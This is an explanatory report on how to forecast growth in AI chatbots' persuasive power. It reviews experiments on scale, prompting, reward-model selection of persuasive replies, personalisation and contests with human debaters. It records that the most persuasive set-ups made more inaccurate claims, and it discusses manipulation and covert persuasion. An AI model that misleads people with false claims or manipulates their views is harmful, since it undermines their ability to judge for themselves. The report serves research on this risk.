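# Will AI Become More Persuasive as Personalisation and Emotional Intelligence Combine? How to Forecast It and Which Trends to Watch

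## What is being forecast and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion means changing what people believe, prefer or do through text or speech that an AI system produces. Nearly all the research concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing. Unlike a leaflet or television advert, which gives everyone the same words, a chatbot bases its next message on what the person has just typed. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) saw a new kind of risk in that exchange, partly because it can go on long enough for small shifts to pass unnoticed and partly because no human reviews most of it.

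Public worry about AI persuasion predates most of the experiments on it. On 25 October 2023, UK time, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the remark for Fox News the following week, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, still used it to introduce the subject three years later. Altman predicted only that superhuman persuasion would come well before AI surpasses people at general intelligence, so he could still be right if it came after AI that merely matches them. He gave no date and did not say what would count as superhuman.

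By October 2025, Sam Altman had a different worry. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that a model talking to the whole world might subtly convince people of things without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade.

### Persuasion and manipulation

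*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" in the narrow sense of giving people reasons they can inspect and, if they like, reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Suppose a council tells a chatbot to win support for a bypass. Quoting traffic counts that a resident can look up would be persuasion, while hinting that her neighbours will shun her if she objects would be manipulation.

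Many authors use "persuasion" more broadly. El-Sayed and colleagues call the traffic-count approach "rational persuasion" and use "persuasion" for both. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also includes deception, relationship-building and the invention of new ideologies.

The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues, who define it carefully, acknowledge this with the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about her body in the same session. Nagging and guilt trips happen openly, yet most people would still call them manipulative, so secrecy is not a reliable test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses this difficulty. Accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because a surgeon can truthfully tell a patient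 that 90% survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that the first wording wins more consent. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) finds the line similarly blurred wherever an advocate selects facts to suit a case.

An appeal to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative either. A chatbot that responds appropriately to someone's grief, for example, hasn't manipulated them by doing so. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence that can work independently of an argument's merits, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people who deliberate well also take their feelings into account.

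Most experiments measure total influence without separating manipulation from honest persuasion. If a participant's agreement rises from 50 to 61, the result is recorded the same way whether good evidence or a scare story moved her. To separate the two, a researcher would have to label every tactic in the transcript and then establish which ones made the difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, did part of this. It counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured changes in belief and behaviour. It called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because honest and manipulative passages could both have contributed to the changes. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict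 the size of the change. Researchers therefore cannot yet subtract the manipulative part from the total, so for now a forecast of AI's persuasive power has to cover both honest persuasion and manipulation.

### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the largest public study of the subject, run with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its procedure is close to standard. British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, read a statement of a political position and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to chat with a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group that got no persuasion. Afterwards they rated the statement again. The persuasive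 chats could run from two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

To calculate the persuasive effect, the researchers average the second ratings in each group and subtract the control group's average from the other group's. AISI's plain-language summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, defines persuasion as this difference. It is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one step on the scale from 0 to 100. The study's three experiments yielded 76,977 responses, and Simon puts the number of participants at more than 42,000.

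Random assignment matters because people who choose to argue about politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't. It makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so any difference in their views at the end must come from the chat or from chance. This holds only if people stay to the end. If the persuasive chat irritates some participants into quitting, those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, depending on the experiment. They recalculated their results as if none of those people had changed their views, and the main findings held.

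In a hypothetical example, two groups both begin with an average rating of 50. The average rises to 61 in the group that has a persuasive chat and to 52 in the control group, which has a neutral chat about a topic such as holidays. The persuasive effect is 61 − 52 = 9 pp. The control group's ratings rose by 2 pp without any persuasion because people's answers drift when they answer the same question twice. Comparing the persuaded group's ratings before and after the chat would wrongly attribute this drift to the chatbot and give an effect of 11 pp.

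If the control group had instead read a one-page written case for the same position and finished at 58, the effect would drop to 3 pp, even though the chatbot and the people it talked to were the same. The 3 pp would measure how much more persuasive the conversation was than the written case. Hackenburg and colleagues also made this comparison and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinion 2.94 pp further in conversation than through a 200-word message, a gain of 41%. That implies roughly 7 pp for the message and 10 pp for the conversation, each measured against no persuasion.

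Comparing AI with human persuaders is a stricter test still. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 pp relative to a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 pp further. The AI's effect is therefore 4.6 pp relative to the debaters or 12.9 pp relative to the neutral chat.

The measured size of a persuasive effect depends partly on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants talked to a chatbot about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics concerned people's dealings with AI chatbots, and merely chatting with one might shift a person's views on those topics. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that already leaned towards one side. Their effects therefore measure what the model added to slanted reading, and will tend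 to look smaller than effects measured against unrelated conversation.

Units complicate comparisons between studies as much as control groups do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) That was 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot argued against whatever view each person already held, and the paper also calculated that 21 more people in every hundred would take the chatbot's side in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. This figure is larger because a modest shift in opinion can change the votes of people near the middle.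 So 0.36, 12 and 21 all describe the same conversations, and combining results from different studies without converting them to the same unit can easily produce a trend that isn't there.

The choice of participants can also distort comparisons between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that the most persuasive combination of the factors they tested would move people by 15.9 percentage points on average, but by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. A later study that recruited only people who disagreed could report a much larger effect even if the AI had not improved.

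### Personalisation, emotional skill, voice and body sensing

A plain text chatbot has little information beyond the text of the conversation. Four additions might make it more persuasive. Consumer products often combine several of them, so it helps to define each one separately.

Personalisation means adapting a message to facts that the model has, or infers, about the person. Studies differ in how much detail they give the model. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine further items such as age, gender and party. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used an AI to supply a document, written by that AI, describing their preferences. If personalisation based on a few facts doesn't increase persuasion, personalisation based on more detailed information still could.

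Emotional skill is a model's ability to recognise what a person feels and respond in a way the person finds fitting, whether or not the model feels anything itself. Voice means that the model speaks its words aloud, with pace and tone, instead of printing them. Body sensing gives the model signals such as the person's heart rate, pupil size, facial expression or tone of voice.

A microphone can serve two of these purposes, because it lets a person talk to the model and also picks up the tremor in her voice. If researchers add all of these features at once and people's opinions shift more, they can't tell which feature caused the change. They need to add the features one at a time, with the same model and topic, before they can measure the effect of combining them.

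### Three ways for persuasion to grow

Growth in AI persuasion could mean that each conversation shifts opinion further than it used to, that persuaders can reach more people for the same money, or that AI has more influence on real decisions, such as votes, purchases and donations. Any of these can change without the others.

Lower costs can let a campaign persuade more people even if what the chatbot writes doesn't improve. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, a campaign spends $48 to $75 on each voter it wins over by chatbot and $100 on each one it wins over by traditional means. On those figures, a campaign with $100,000 would persuade between about 1,300 and 2,100 voters instead of 1,000.

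Persuasion can also fail to reach people even when the effect per conversation is large. Velez and colleagues tested a single open conversation and also a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks over eight weeks, which added arguments about basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The everyday chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single conversation. Two in five people assigned to it never encountered the topic.

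What people do, such as signing a petition or giving money, has to be measured separately from what they say they think. Researchers call the first a behavioural outcome and the second an attitude outcome. For behaviour, one percentage point means one person in a hundred. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both outcomes across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. They found almost no relation between how far a combination moved support for a petition and how many signatures it produced (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). An upward trend in effects on attitudes is therefore weak evidence of an upward trend in effects on behaviour.

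### A forecast that could prove false

"Superhuman persuasion" is a poor target for a forecast because informed people already disagree about whether it has arrived. Linch sorts persuaders into four tiers: the median human, the median professional, the best humans alive, and the superhuman. On his broad definition, and giving more weight to real-world persuasion than to laboratory results, he places current AI between the first two tiers. Someone with the same evidence who counted only timed text conversations, where AI has beaten champion debaters, could reasonably place it much higher.

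One testable forecast is that, by 31 December 2028, the largest qualifying experiment will find that a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time), with personalisation and emotional skill both switched on, moves opinion in text conversation by at least 18 percentage points relative to a neutral chat. The forecast also requires the model to beat its plain version, with both switched off, by at least 3 percentage points in the same experiment.

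To qualify, an experiment must be preregistered, meaning researchers file their plan before collecting data. It must cover at least ten policy issues, recruit ordinary adults and not just opponents, and put at least 1,000 people in each group. If several experiments qualify, only the largest counts, so that one lucky result among many is not enough. If no one runs a qualifying experiment, the question is void.

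The thresholds are judgement calls based on earlier results. In the debater research, Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's effect at 13.9 pp against a neutral chat, averaged over two experiments, and the best combination in the 2025 study reached 15.9 pp. A result of 18 pp would be clearly above both. The 3 pp margin is needed because a model could reach 18 pp by supplying more facts, without any contribution from personal data or emotional skill. Personalisation alone never added more than 1 pp in the 2025 study, so 3 pp would be well above that.

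The group size follows from the margin of error on a difference between two groups of n people, which is about 1.96 × s × √(2/n), where s is the spread of the final ratings after allowing for the first ones. Assuming s is 20 points, groups of 1,000 give a margin of about 1.8 pp, so the experiment should usually detect a true gap of 3 pp. With groups of 100, the margin is 5.5 pp, and the experiment could not distinguish a 3 pp gap from zero.

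Passing this test would show only that AI has become more persuasive per conversation. The corresponding test for reach is the cost per persuaded person in a live campaign, and the test for decisions is a difference in votes, purchases or donations among people who weren't paid to chat.

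## Reading the trend across models so far

A forecast for the end of 2028 needs a starting level and a rate of growth. Plotting every published persuasive effect against the model's release date and drawing a line through the points would be a poor guide to either, because the studies differ in too many ways. Besides their control groups, units and participants, they differ in their topics, the length of their conversations and the prompts (written instructions) given to the model, and any of these can shift the result by several points.

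*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, on American adults in August 2025 and again in November. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average effect was about 12 points in August and 10 in November. Grok 4 had probably not become less persuasive, because the two experiments assigned positions differently. In August, it argued either that immigrants without legal status should get cheaper in-state college tuition or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour, whatever the person already believed. In November, it argued against each person's existing view, so it sometimes had to take the opposite positions, and it was less persuasive when it did. On the two positions that both experiments tested, its effect rose from 12 to 14 points, perhaps because in November it spoke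 only to people who disagreed. A forecaster could therefore conclude that the same model became less or more persuasive within three months, depending on which results they plotted.

### Linking experiments through shared models

A sounder method is to compare models only within the same experiment, then connect two experiments through a model that appears in both. This assumes that each measured effect is the sum of a part due to the model, a part due to the experiment and some chance error. Subtracting Grok 4's effect from another model's effect in the same experiment removes the part due to the experiment.

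Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation of this kind. On the two shared positions, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 beat Grok 4 by an average of 1.9 pp in August. Their successors, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, beat Grok 4 by 4.1 pp in November. One round of releases therefore seems to have added about 2.2 pp, but the margin of error is about 2.5 pp either way, so the true gain could be zero. Some of the measured gain may also come from comparing Gemini 3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter and cheaper model.

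In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply a fuller version of the method to tests of general ability, such as mathematics and coding. They give each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve in C − D, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They fit the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, which puts models that were never given the same test on one scale. This depends on overlap between the sets of tests given to different models, and they exclude any model with three or fewer test results.

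Persuasion experiments have far less overlap in the models they test. Researchers could create it cheaply by including one old model in every new experiment, ideally one they can download, since a company can alter or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

### From single messages to conversations

The earliest trend data come from short written arguments. In 2024 Anthropic compared generations of its Claude models by asking people how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Each generation was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, could roughly match human writers, but Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, note that this result depended heavily on the prompt.

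A larger comparison soon made the trend look less steep. According to Chen and colleagues, it covered 24 models, up to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and gave each reader a single message. It was published in 2025 as *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, and the returns diminished sharply. An earlier version was called *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*. Both titles fit the same curve, because in a logarithmic relationship every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of persuasion. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) adds only as much as going from 1 to 10 billion.

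Conversation seems to leave more room for improvement than written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by about 3 percentage points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with OpenAI's later GPT-4.5. A chart that starts with written messages from 2024 and ends with conversations from 2026 would therefore rise by about 3 points even if the models had not improved. In the same study, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect about a month after their conversations with GPT-4o.

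### How much does scale add?

The Levers study, which *Science* published in December 2025, is the best evidence on what drives the trend. It covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Many of its 42,357 participants took part in more than one experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by the total computation used in pre-training, the first and most general stage of a model's training. The largest model, Grok 3, used about 60,000 times as much as the smallest, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Developers don't publish this figure for most commercial models, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in scale was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp (95% interval: 1.07 to 2.13).

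That average combines two different results. The researchers trained one set of open models identically for conversation, so that they differed mainly in scale, and the gain among those models was 1.83 pp. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. For the kind of model most people use, the data are therefore consistent with both no gain from scale and a gain as large as the overall average.

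GPT-4o shows why the commercial results are so scattered. The March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and Grok 3 (9.1 pp), although the researchers estimate that those models took about five and twelve times as much computation to train. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had the same estimated scale as the March 2025 one, moved opinion by 8.6 pp. In a direct comparison, the gap between the two versions was 3.5 pp, slightly more than the 3.2 pp gain that the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in scale.

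OpenAI has not explained which changes in post-training caused the difference, or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. The difference also means that results from a study that identifies its model only as "GPT-4o" are hard to compare with those from other experiments.

### Training and prompting a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues then post-trained models specifically to persuade. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added 0.26 percentage points to the persuasive effect, too little to distinguish from zero.

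A second method worked better. The researchers trained a separate model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 pp to an average of 7.3 pp for two open models from Meta's Llama family. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 to 9 pp, according to the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and many models of this size can run on a laptop.

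Frontier models gained only 0.63 pp from the same method. Their drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The reward model also selected only among drafts written under a single prompt, and the researchers expect that selecting across prompts would help. The method could therefore probably produce a gain larger than 0.63 pp.

Dalmiere and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with one of the same small Llama models. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Training it further to prefer winning arguments over losing ones added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Several differences could explain the disagreement. Their 835 participants read texts instead of having a conversation, and their model had first been trained on conspiracy websites, which may have left more for fine-tuning to repair. Their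 preference training also changed the model itself, whereas a reward model selects among finished drafts.

The sample was small too. With five groups of about 167 people, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile effect from the preference stage. The same caution applies to the finding that GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text. The Levers study deserves much more weight on which training method works best, and the safer conclusion from the two studies together is that some kind of persuasion training can make a small model much more persuasive.

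Prompting needs no training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values and to listen at length before arguing. The most effective was an instruction to supply facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The moral and listening prompts did worse than the basic instruction. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 pp of persuasion.

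### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check 466,769 of them, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate overall, but the share was lower for the most persuasive set-ups. The information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Even the reward model, which did not take accuracy into account, lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

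Newer and larger models were not reliably more truthful. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The share was 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than GPT-4.5.

Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims so quickly than the reason the models persuade people. When the larger Llama model was told to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the analysis allowed for the total number of claims.

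The study's 15.9 pp estimate for the best combination of factors has the same weakness. It comes from the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These averaged 22.5 claims each, compared with 5.6 across the whole study, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. If developers make models more careful with facts, the models might lose some of the measured persuasive power as they make fewer errors, but only if being more careful also means making fewer claims.

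### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Chen and colleagues tested a later generation of models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 was generally the least, with GPT and Gemini models in between. In November, the share of people who took Claude Sonnet 4.5's side was 19 percentage points higher than in the control group. The difference was 16 points for GPT-5, 15 for Gemini 3 and 12 for Grok 4. The experiments covered only two issues, both familiar in American politics, so the ranking could easily change on other topics.

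The information prompt's advantage in the Levers study carried over only partly. The prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 people in every hundred to 11. Averaged over all models, it had no advantage in the number of people who changed sides. On the full five-point answer scale, it had a slight advantage on both issues in both experiments, averaging about 0.9 pp when converted to a 0–100 scale. That is well below the 2.3 pp in the Levers study, but the two studies' results differ less than the number of people who changed sides suggests.

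GPT-5 looks more persuasive than GPT-4.1 under the plain instruction but less persuasive under the information prompt, so a time series that always uses the same prompt could be misleading. Testing each model with several prompts and recording its best result would come closer to what a determined campaign could achieve, provided that researchers choose the best prompt on one group of people and measure its effect on another.

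### Ties with humans and wins over them

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines the results of seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. On average, AI and people persuaded about equally well. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which would be half a point on a scale from 0 to 100 if people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points.

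The search for studies closed on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in any of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and seven used a single message, so the AI could not respond to the person. The contests in which AI beat champion debaters began in October 2025, included newer models and were all live conversations.

The results also vary widely, and an average of zero can come from combining studies in which AI won with others in which it lost. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies and the rest reflects chance. Model, format and topic together accounted for most of those differences, but 12 results are far too few to tell which of the three mattered most.

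One research group has results from before and after the change. Chen, Kalla, Le and others found chatbots and campaign adverts about equally persuasive in an earlier experiment, which is among the seven. When Chen and colleagues tested the models of August 2025, the chatbots were clearly more persuasive. On college tuition, they persuaded 20 people in every hundred, compared with 13.5 for a short video advert. On the minimum wage, the chatbots persuaded 14 and the advert 6. The advert's figure for the minimum wage comes from the earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants, because a technical fault had replaced the new video with a blank page.

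An advert of under a minute is a weak comparison for a chatbot that can answer objections for several minutes. The earlier chatbots had the same advantage and only matched the adverts, so the change is decent evidence that models improved between the two experiments. It is probably the most direct evidence available, though it does not give a precise rate of improvement.

### Extrapolating from scale

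The Levers study offers another way to estimate a rate. Algorithms, meaning the methods developers use to build and train models, keep improving, so reaching a given level of performance takes less computation every year. Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If a sixfold better algorithm has the same effect on persuasion as sixfold more computation, and each tenfold increase adds 1.59 pp, the yearly growth is

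1.59 × log₁₀(6) = 1.59 × 0.78 ≈ 1.2 pp.

The logarithm converts a sixfold gain into a fraction of a tenfold one, a little over three-quarters.

Developers have also been spending more on computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Adding that would raise the estimate to 2.3 pp. Less generous assumptions reduce it a good deal:

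| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in computation | Gain per tenfold increase | Growth in persuasive effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | none | 1.59 pp (all models) | 1.2 pp |
| 6-fold | 5-fold | 1.59 pp (all models) | 2.3 pp |
| 2-fold | none | 1.59 pp (all models) | 0.5 pp |
| 6-fold | none | 0.32 pp (commercial models) | 0.2 pp |

The sixfold figure is at the high end of the twofold to sixfold improvement estimated by a 2024 study, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. A single yearly rate may not exist, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as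 much to reach a better level. If other improvements behave the same way, algorithmic progress would slow when growth in computation slows, and the first row of the table would be too optimistic.

The assumption that the 1.59 pp slope carries over is weaker still. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the raw computation used to train each model and did not adjust for better algorithms. Nobody has shown that a small model trained with better algorithms persuades as well as a large one. Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from tests of general ability, which seems a poor guide to persuasion. On their scale, Grok 4 scores 2.51 and Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26, yet Grok 4 persuaded people less than Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability drive the gains in persuasion, but their own ranking of models doesn't fit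 that conclusion well.

Results from newer models are inconclusive. The Levers study put the frontier at 10.6 pp in spring 2025, and AI reached 13.9 pp in the later contest with debaters. The increase may not reflect fast growth, because the later experiments used the information prompt throughout and had longer conversations, on issues that the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. The prompt alone could account for a good part of the difference.

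A rate of 1.2 pp a year is still a reasonable starting point for the contribution of scale and algorithms, though anything from 0.2 to 2.3 pp is plausible. Post-training adds further gains, which arrive in jumps. At 1.2 pp a year, it would take almost three years to match GPT-4o's gain between August 2024 and March 2025.

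## What moves opinions and what moves actions

A trend in persuasion lasts only while whatever drives it can keep growing. If models have become more persuasive by supplying more facts per conversation, the growth will slow once people have no time to read more, however capable the models become. Reading time matters much less if some other skill is responsible. Forecasters therefore need to know what models do that changes minds, and whether it also gets people to act.

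The best evidence comes from two projects led by Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and Oxford. One is a contest between AI and human persuaders, and is mostly about opinions. The other is a pair of experiments with real petitions. It is about actions, and its results suggest a different mechanism.

### The contest with human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the contest between October 2025 and May 2026, collecting 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, the software paired each person at random with an AI model, a human persuader or a neutral chatbot. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two sides took strict turns, and the persuasive chats lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes.

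The human persuaders included random members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 professional canvassers, whose job is to ask strangers for support or donations. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The debaters each held about five practice conversations first, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

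AI moved opinion 8.2 pp further than random laypeople did, 5.9 pp further than the canvassers and 4.6 pp further than the elite debaters. The 4.6 pp estimate pools several experiments. In the first experiment that included the debaters, the AI's lead over them was 6.0 pp.

No individual human did better than the AI either. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation among persuaders of the same kind was only about 0.7 pp. A debater two standard deviations above the average would therefore beat it by about 1.4 pp, well short of what was needed to match the AI.

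The software put the humans at a disadvantage by blocking pasting, to keep AI-written text out of their messages, and by stopping them from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people who could normally paste in prepared answers. This limitation matters because speed, rather than better judgement, was central to the AI's win.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

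After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. A practice tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at key moments in their past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 pp, down from 6.0 pp, though some of that narrowing may be chance because the two figures come from different experiments. The coached debaters wrote slightly longer messages but took longer to write them, so they may have learned what to say without being able to say it fast enough.

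The researchers then handicapped the AI. They held its messages to about the length of a debater's and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, some overshooting and others undershooting. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using the formula

ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

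where E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 57) / 0.6 = 47 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
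|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

Slowing the AI down erased its 4.1-percentage-point lead over the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from how much text it could deliver in a given time. Hackenburg made the same point in an interview, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), and suggested that AI developers and regulators could deliberately slow models down as a safeguard.

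The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences might also put people off, whatever the sentences contain. Participants' ratings suggest that it did, to some extent. On scales from 0 to 100, the slowed AI scored about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned, and 6 to 7 points lower for how enjoyable it was and how well people felt understood. The ratings that depend most on information fell most, but the handicap clearly did more than remove information.

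### Why more claims might persuade

The researchers measured information by claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in one conversation. "Britain spent more on debt interest than on schools" counts even if it is false, but "we owe it to our children" does not. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone as among the AI groups alone. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, humans were only 0.9 percentage points less persuasive than AI, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so long messages probably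 don't persuade through length alone.

These are still correlations between groups. The researchers set the speed and length of the slowed AI's messages, which reduced the number of claims. Experiments that directly vary how many facts an AI uses are better evidence of cause. The Levers study told models to supply more facts, which made them more persuasive. Hause Lin and colleagues told a model to use no factual claims, and *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, describes the resulting loss of persuasive power as substantial. Given both results, information very probably causes some of the effect.

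In 71% of the contest's human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, considers it an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but not humans. The contest suggests that the difference may be smaller than it seemed, because humans who made more claims were also more persuasive, but they couldn't make nearly as many as the chatbots.

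Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the number of claims matters, but can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might persuade people a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a given person cares about. Or people could take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

Which explanation is right matters for a forecast. If a long list of arguments works because it eventually includes one that persuades the listener, a model that knew the listener could get the same result with five claims as with 37. If people are responding to the number of claims, personalisation would help much less.

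### How much room is left for more facts

In the contest, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 is log₂(37/12) ≈ 1.6 halvings, and it cost the AI 4.2 pp. Each doubling is therefore worth about

4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 pp.

This is probably a little generous, because it attributes the whole loss to missing claims, when some of it may be due to the tedium of waiting.

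The Levers study's estimate of 0.3 pp per claim is a rough check on the logarithmic curve. On that curve, when a conversation already contains n claims, the next one adds about 3.75/n pp. That gives 0.3 pp at 12 claims, in line with the Levers estimate, but only 0.1 pp at 37. An AI that already makes 37 claims would need another 37 to gain 2.6 pp.

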